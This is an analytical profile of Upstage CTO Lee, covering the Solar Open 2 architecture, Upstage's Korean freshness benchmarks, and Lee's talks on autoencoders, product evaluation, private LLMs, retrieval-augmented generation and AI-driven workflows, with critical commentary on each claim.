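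In that report Upstage expected to enlarge the model to about 200 billion parameters by depth up-scaling. Instead, it kept 48 layers and raised the number of experts per layer from 128 to 320, which brought Solar Open 2, released on 22 July 2026, to 250 billion parameters. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the team carried over only the weights that fitted both designs, 5.69 billion or about 2.3% of the new model, and started the rest from random values. It chose not to duplicate the old experts because the copies might have stayed too similar.

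In a trial on a slightly smaller model, the head start reduced the training needed to reach a certain level of error from 21.5 to 12.6 billion tokens. The report presents this as a 1.7-fold gain, but the full training used about 12 trillion tokens, so if the saving stayed at about 9 billion, it would be less than a thousandth of the total. The advantage was still growing when the comparison ended, so the real benefit may be larger, but the trial does not show by how much.

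The other big change was in attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. With ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Solar Open 2 keeps ordinary attention in 12 layers. The other 36 use a kind that needs less computation and stores a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens. The model can take in about a million tokens at once, up from 128,000.

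안 (2026), in *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개…"GPU 2장으로 실무형 AI 구현"*, quotes Lee telling the launch audience that the new structure cut memory use and computation to about a quarter. Lee also credited the model's skill at practical tasks to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in simulated coding and office work. The article identifies Lee as CTO, so Lee still held that post in late July 2026, three months after the April biography.

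Upstage reported that Solar Open 2 had the highest average on Korean benchmarks of all the models it compared. The commercial models in that comparison were the faster, cheaper ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. On Ko-GDPval, a test of Korean office work, Solar Open 2 roughly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model more than six times its size, but Upstage wrote that test itself. The government's evaluation is a more independent sign of quality. 최 (2026) reported in *LG AI·SKT·업스테이지, 정부 독자 AI 기반모델 2차 평가 통과…모티프는 탈락* that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage passed the second round of the government's AI foundation model project in August, while Motif Technologies was eliminated. Lablup, which helps keep Upstage's training servers running, told ZDNet Korea in October that the number of servers had doubled from 60 to 120 for the third round.

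Both technical reports list Lee under "Contributors" rather than "Core Contributors". The first report has 28 core contributors. Lee's group consists of Lee, Sung Kim and academics from outside the company, so it seems to be for executives and advisers. Neither list describes Lee's part in the work.

### Benchmarks with answers that change

The right answers in Ko-H5, as in most benchmarks, never changed, so a model could score well with out-of-date knowledge. Ko-FreshQA and its companion Ko-RealtimeQA, both from December 2026, address this weakness. Ko-FreshQA's questions cover ten fields, including politics, the economy and sport. Upstage sorted the questions by how fast their answers change, how many reasoning steps they need and whether they contain a false assumption.

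김 reported that Upstage plans to recheck all the answers once a year. That may be enough for a sports record, but a central bank can change its base rate several times in a year. Unless Upstage corrects such answers sooner, the benchmark will mark an up-to-date model's answer wrong.

Ko-RealtimeQA avoids this by using new questions every month, starting with the June 2026 edition. Upstage writes them from announcements on Policy Briefing, the government's policy news site. It tests models with and without search results to separate what they learned in training from what they can look up. New questions also guard against contamination better than keeping questions secret does, because a model can't have trained on news that didn't exist yet. The weakness is that all the questions come from one source, so a model could be good at finding government announcements but poor at finding anything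 else.

The benchmarks are part of a research programme funded by the science ministry and led by ETRI, a state research institute. Both are free to download, so outsiders can examine them in a way that was never possible with Ko-H5. The announcement quotes Kim but does not name Lee, so it is not evidence that Lee should be credited with either benchmark.

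## What Lee has said in talks and writing

Lee's papers are joint work, so Lee's own opinions are easier to find in talks and articles. Lee wrote one signed article and one set of slides, but most published accounts of the other talks come from learners, organisers and colleagues, and are less close to Lee's actual words.

### The autoencoder lecture

The earliest talk is a Korean lecture, 오토인코더의 모든 것 ("All About Autoencoders"), which Lee gave at a seminar run by D2, Naver's programme for software developers. It probably dates from 2017. One learner's notes on the lecture include a chart that the researcher Ian Goodfellow presented in December 2016, which suggests that the lecture came later. According to StartupTing, Lee lectured on autoencoders while working at NCSOFT, a job that ended in 2017.

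An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input. The first half, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a code, and the second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the code. Because the code is much shorter than the image, the network has to learn a compact description of the images to rebuild them.

At the start of the lecture, Lee connected this design to four ideas, according to the blogger sigirace's summary in *autoencoder 1*. Training is unsupervised, meaning nobody has to label the images, since each image is its own correct answer. Reducing the error amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, which adjusts a model to make the training data as probable as possible. The encoder does manifold learning, which looks for the few ways the data really vary. The decoder is a generative model because it turns numbers into images.

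A plain autoencoder is poor at making new images, since a code picked at random usually decodes to nonsense. The variational autoencoder (VAE) fixes this. For each image *x*, its encoder gives a probability distribution over codes, *q*(*z*|*x*), instead of a single code *z*, and training maximises:

E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well. The second measures how far the codes are from a simple bell-shaped distribution, *p*(*z*), and because it is subtracted, training keeps them close. After training, a code drawn at random from *p*(*z*) should decode to a plausible new image. The expression cannot exceed log *p*(*x*), the log-probability of the image, so raising it is an indirect way to maximise likelihood.

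Lee published several generative models online, including a VAE for handwritten digits. Students were still using his lecture years later. In October 2022, curieuxjy's blog post *VAE 리뷰* went through the original VAE paper and recommended Lee's lecture, the source it cited most, to anyone who wanted a deeper understanding. Five years is a long time for teaching material to stay in use in this field, though we can't tell from a few blogs how many people watched the lecture.

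### Designing the test as well as the model

Lee's talk at StartupTing, probably in spring 2021, was partly about why a good research model can make a bad product. According to KAIST's summary, Lee told the students that in research the training data, test data and scoring rule are usually fixed, and the task is to find a better model. A product team starts with none of the three. It can easily build a model that does well in its own "offline" tests and badly in "online" use by real customers. Lee advised making the offline tests as similar as possible to real use and basing the model's specifications on them.

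The example was software that turns a photograph of a formula into LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset mathematics, so that people don't have to type it. Before training anything, the team has to decide what kind of images it needs, how many, and what the software should output for each. The choice of data depends on the design of the model, but the team can't settle the design without data, so it has to keep revising both until they fit.

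The summary ends the example there, but the tests could go wrong in several ways. LaTeX often has more than one way to write a formula. For example, `x^2` and `x^{2}` print identically, so a test that compared the code character by character would mark some correct answers wrong. A test made from clean textbook scans would overstate how well the software works for a student who photographs a blackboard.

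Lee slightly overstates the contrast, since research tests aren't always fixed either, as the Naver team's own work on benchmarks had shown. That work may well have prompted Lee's interest in testing.

Lee also said that an established company usually adds AI to a business whose processes stay much the same, and has to protect services that people already rely on. A startup can design its processes around AI. Lee's example was Tesla compared with traditional carmakers. Lee considered choosing the right project more important for a startup than collecting data or training the model.

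### The case for private language models

Lee made the business case for smaller language models in Korean-language slides for South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute. The slides carry the name 이활석, and their title translates as "Opportunities and Strategy in Generative AI as Upstage Sees Them". Their latest source is from 26 August 2023, so he gave the talk on or after that date. Only the slides are available, so any qualifications he may have added aloud are missing.

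Lee first described older chatbots, which combined five models to work out what the user wanted, pick out names and dates, manage the conversation, choose an action and write the reply. A single LLM could do all this and much more, but it still did some tasks badly. Lee therefore proposed connecting it to databases and other software to supply current information and reduce false answers. A "dialogue manager" would divide the work between a large model and several small ones. The small models would handle simple, frequent requests more cheaply and take on tasks the large model didn't do well enough.

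Lee expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to develop in the same way. He thought it would be a "collective intelligence" of many models and tools instead of one model.

The opportunity for Upstage was the private LLM, Lee's term for a model that a customer trains on its own data and keeps under its own control. Lee gave four reasons to want one:

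- **Control:** the customer can see how the system works and combine it freely with other tools.
- **Data security:** the model can run on the customer's own computers, so no information has to leave the company.
- **Performance:** training on the customer's data and adding suitable tools make the model better at the customer's tasks.
- **Cost:** the customer can choose a model just large enough for the job.

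These models would have fewer than 100 billion parameters. To show that they could be good enough, Lee collected comparisons with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time.

| Task | Ranking in Lee's slides, best first |
|---|---|
| General benchmarks | GPT-4, 70B model, GPT-3.5 |
| Turning questions into database queries | GPT-4, 15B model, GPT-3.5 |
| Writing code | Tuned 30B model, GPT-4, untuned 30B model, GPT-3.5 |
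| Summarising | GPT-4, human, 70B model, GPT-3.5 |
| Medicine | Human expert, 33B model, human pass mark, GPT-3.5 |

The smaller models beat GPT-3.5 in every comparison but beat GPT-4 in only one, and the medical comparison doesn't include GPT-4. The win over GPT-4 was reported by Phind, the company that had tuned the winning model. It is still impressive that the tuning took only 160,000 examples and three hours on 32 graphics processors, a day after the untuned model came out.

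A weakness in the argument is that "small" covers a wide range of model sizes. Lee's cost slides use a 7-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter, which needs about 7 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good desktop computer. A 70-billion-parameter model needs ten times as much. None of the five comparisons includes a 7-billion-parameter model, so the evidence for good performance and for low cost comes from different models.

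Lee answered that models were shrinking fast. According to the slides, the size an openly available model needed to reach the same performance fell to a tenth between February and August 2023. Three model releases are weak evidence of a trend, but SOLAR's leaderboard result that December, with 10.7 billion parameters, was consistent with it.

### The 2023 retrospective

The longest text published under Lee's name is an article on Upstage's website from 22 December 2023. The English version reads like a translation, and at one point uses "the illusion" where Lee must have meant "hallucination", the usual term for a model's false answers. It is therefore a more reliable guide to his ideas than to his exact words. The company's newer site has the same text under the byline "Stan Lee".

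In *2023 Retrospective*, Lee (2023) argued that a startup has almost no chance against large companies in a settled market, but can win while a new industry is forming. Lee gave Microsoft in 1975, Google in 1998 and Facebook in 2004 as examples. Lee saw LLMs as another such opening and expected it to close soon, so Upstage set up its task force that June.

The examples all succeeded, so they can't show how likely a startup is to succeed. Lee acknowledged that only a handful of products survive this stage. The article also points out that OpenAI, Google and Meta were already in the market, which made it more crowded than the examples suggest. The argument works better for the narrower market Upstage chose, where customers need someone to fit a model to their own documents and a large lab may not want the job.

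People had asked Lee how a company known for OCR could suddenly be good at language models. Lee said both fields had come to use the same design, the transformer, so an engineer with a solid grounding in machine learning could move between images and text. This would also explain Lee's own change of field.

Customers had two main worries, false answers and loss of control over their data. For the first, Lee recommended retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search system has just found for it. It works in these steps:

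1. OCR turns paper documents into text, and a parsing program recovers their structure, such as headings and tables.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A database stores the vectors.
4. When a user asks a question, the system searches for the passages most relevant to it.
5. The language model writes an answer based on those passages.

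Lee wrote that RAG works better when the text is well structured, which made Upstage's older document business useful to its new one. *문서이해의한계를 뛰어넘는 인간중심의 Document AI*, a set of slides by 신 (2026), gives an example in which a technical manual has a table of maintenance intervals on page 13, with a note that the conditions for using it are on page 12. If the search finds only the table, the model may give the right interval for the wrong conditions.

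RAG can also fail because the documents are out of date or the model misreads them. Upstage was still releasing benchmarks that test for outdated answers in December 2026, so the problem evidently remained after three years of work.

Lee again proposed private LLMs as the answer to the second worry, but more cautiously than in the slides. The article lists control, data security and cost as their strengths and leaves out performance. Lee wrote that the most urgent question was whether a private model could match ChatGPT within a limited field. Few practical cases existed worldwide, and Lee expected the market's direction to depend on whether satisfied customers appeared in 2024.

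### How the case has held up

Upstage had at least one customer for a tailored system in 2024. According to Amazon's *Upstage releases next generation Solar Pro generative AI LLM on AWS* (2024), South Korea's food and drug safety ministry worked with Upstage on a chatbot, trained on the ministry's internal manuals, that answers the public's questions about cosmetics. The announcement comes from a seller and gives no error rate. Tailored systems were still central to the business two years later. In Money Today's *Supplying 'customized AI solutions' like car engines... B2B expansion officially underway* (2026), Choi Hun, the head of Upstage's enterprise division, compared the company to a supplier that builds engines to order.

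Data security has held up best of Lee's four reasons. In July 2026, 신, a researcher at Korea University, listed finance, law, defence and nuclear power as areas that need private systems because of restrictions on sending documents to outside services. A bank under such restrictions needs the best model it is allowed to use, even if that model isn't as good as the best commercial one.

Upstage slightly exceeded the limit of 100 billion parameters with Solar Open, and Solar Open 2 has 250 billion. But Lee had chosen the limit because of cost, and both models keep costs down by using a mixture of experts. Upstage advertised Solar Open 2 as practical on two graphics processors. This is plausible, since its parameters would take up about 125 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and two processors with 80 gigabytes each could hold them. A customer could therefore still run the model privately, but Lee's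 idea of a private LLM also included training it further on the customer's own data, which would be much harder.

The evidence on performance favours small models mainly for narrow tasks. In mid-2026, for example, specialised systems were still well ahead of general ones at locating text in street photographs. For general office work, Upstage chose to build a much larger model.

Lee was right about the importance of tools, though the claim about AGI remains unsettled. DigitalToday (2026) reported Kim as saying that the first Solar Open could proofread and answer questions but couldn't call tools as an agent, and that its successor could. Upstage reported that the newer model scored 98% on Tau2Bench, a test of agents, compared with 98.5% for Anthropic's Fable 5. But the leading general models also use tools, so tools give a small model no special advantage. Upstage's main product is now one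 large model that calls tools, quite different from the team of 7-billion-parameter models in one of Lee's diagrams.

### From insurance claims to whole workflows

On 11 September 2024, Lee spoke in Seoul at an event that Upstage held with the investment firm SBVA. Hailey Park (2024) summarised the talk for the company in *Recap for Upstage AI Talk Shows in 2024*. Lee's main examples were automating insurance claims and digitising a company's documents. In a claim, OCR reads the papers, a layout program identifies their structure, and an extraction program produces labelled values, such as a treatment date or an amount, that the insurer's software can process.

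Lee also presented depth up-scaling and Solar Pro Preview, a model designed to run on a single graphics processor. According to Park, depth up-scaling improved the cost and time of pre-training fivefold. The summary gives no baseline for this figure, and the SOLAR paper does not report such a measurement, so the figure is hard to interpret.

Lee described a larger change in a KAIST lecture on 27 April 2026, of which only an abstract is available. According to KAIST, Lee divided the use of AI in business into four stages, but the abstract explains only the first and last. In the first, AI improves existing software. In the last, companies build the work around AI, which carries out whole workflows by itself. This is close to the contrast between carmakers and Tesla that Lee drew for KAIST students about five years earlier.

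Document processing was again the main example. Older systems used templates that specified where each item would be on a form, so a hospital that redesigned its bill could break an insurer's software. Newer models process the text and layout together and can adapt to new forms. The lecture also distinguished between roles, tasks, missions and workflows, though the abstract doesn't define them. These distinctions probably matter most for responsibility. If software only reads a claim, a clerk can catch its mistakes, but if it also decides the claim, somebody has to design a way for the customer to appeal.

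### AI risk

The risks Lee discusses are those a business customer would raise: wrong answers, leaked data and dependence on a system the customer can't control. At StartupTing, someone asked Lee, Kim and the researcher Sungjoon Park which ethical guidelines exist and which value they considered most important. KAIST's summary attributes to all three the answer that universities and companies had plenty of guidelines to consult. It does not record a choice of value.

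Searches in Korean and English found no interview with Lee from 2025 or 2026 and nothing by Lee on broader AI safety, alignment, regulation or national AI policy. Even at the launch of Solar Open 2, a model for a government project, Lee's reported remarks were about memory, computation and training. Upstage's public positions on some of these subjects come from Kim, who gave the company's presentation on AI ethics and reliability in Washington in September 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Presents as Korea's Representative at the Korea-US ICT Policy Forum*.
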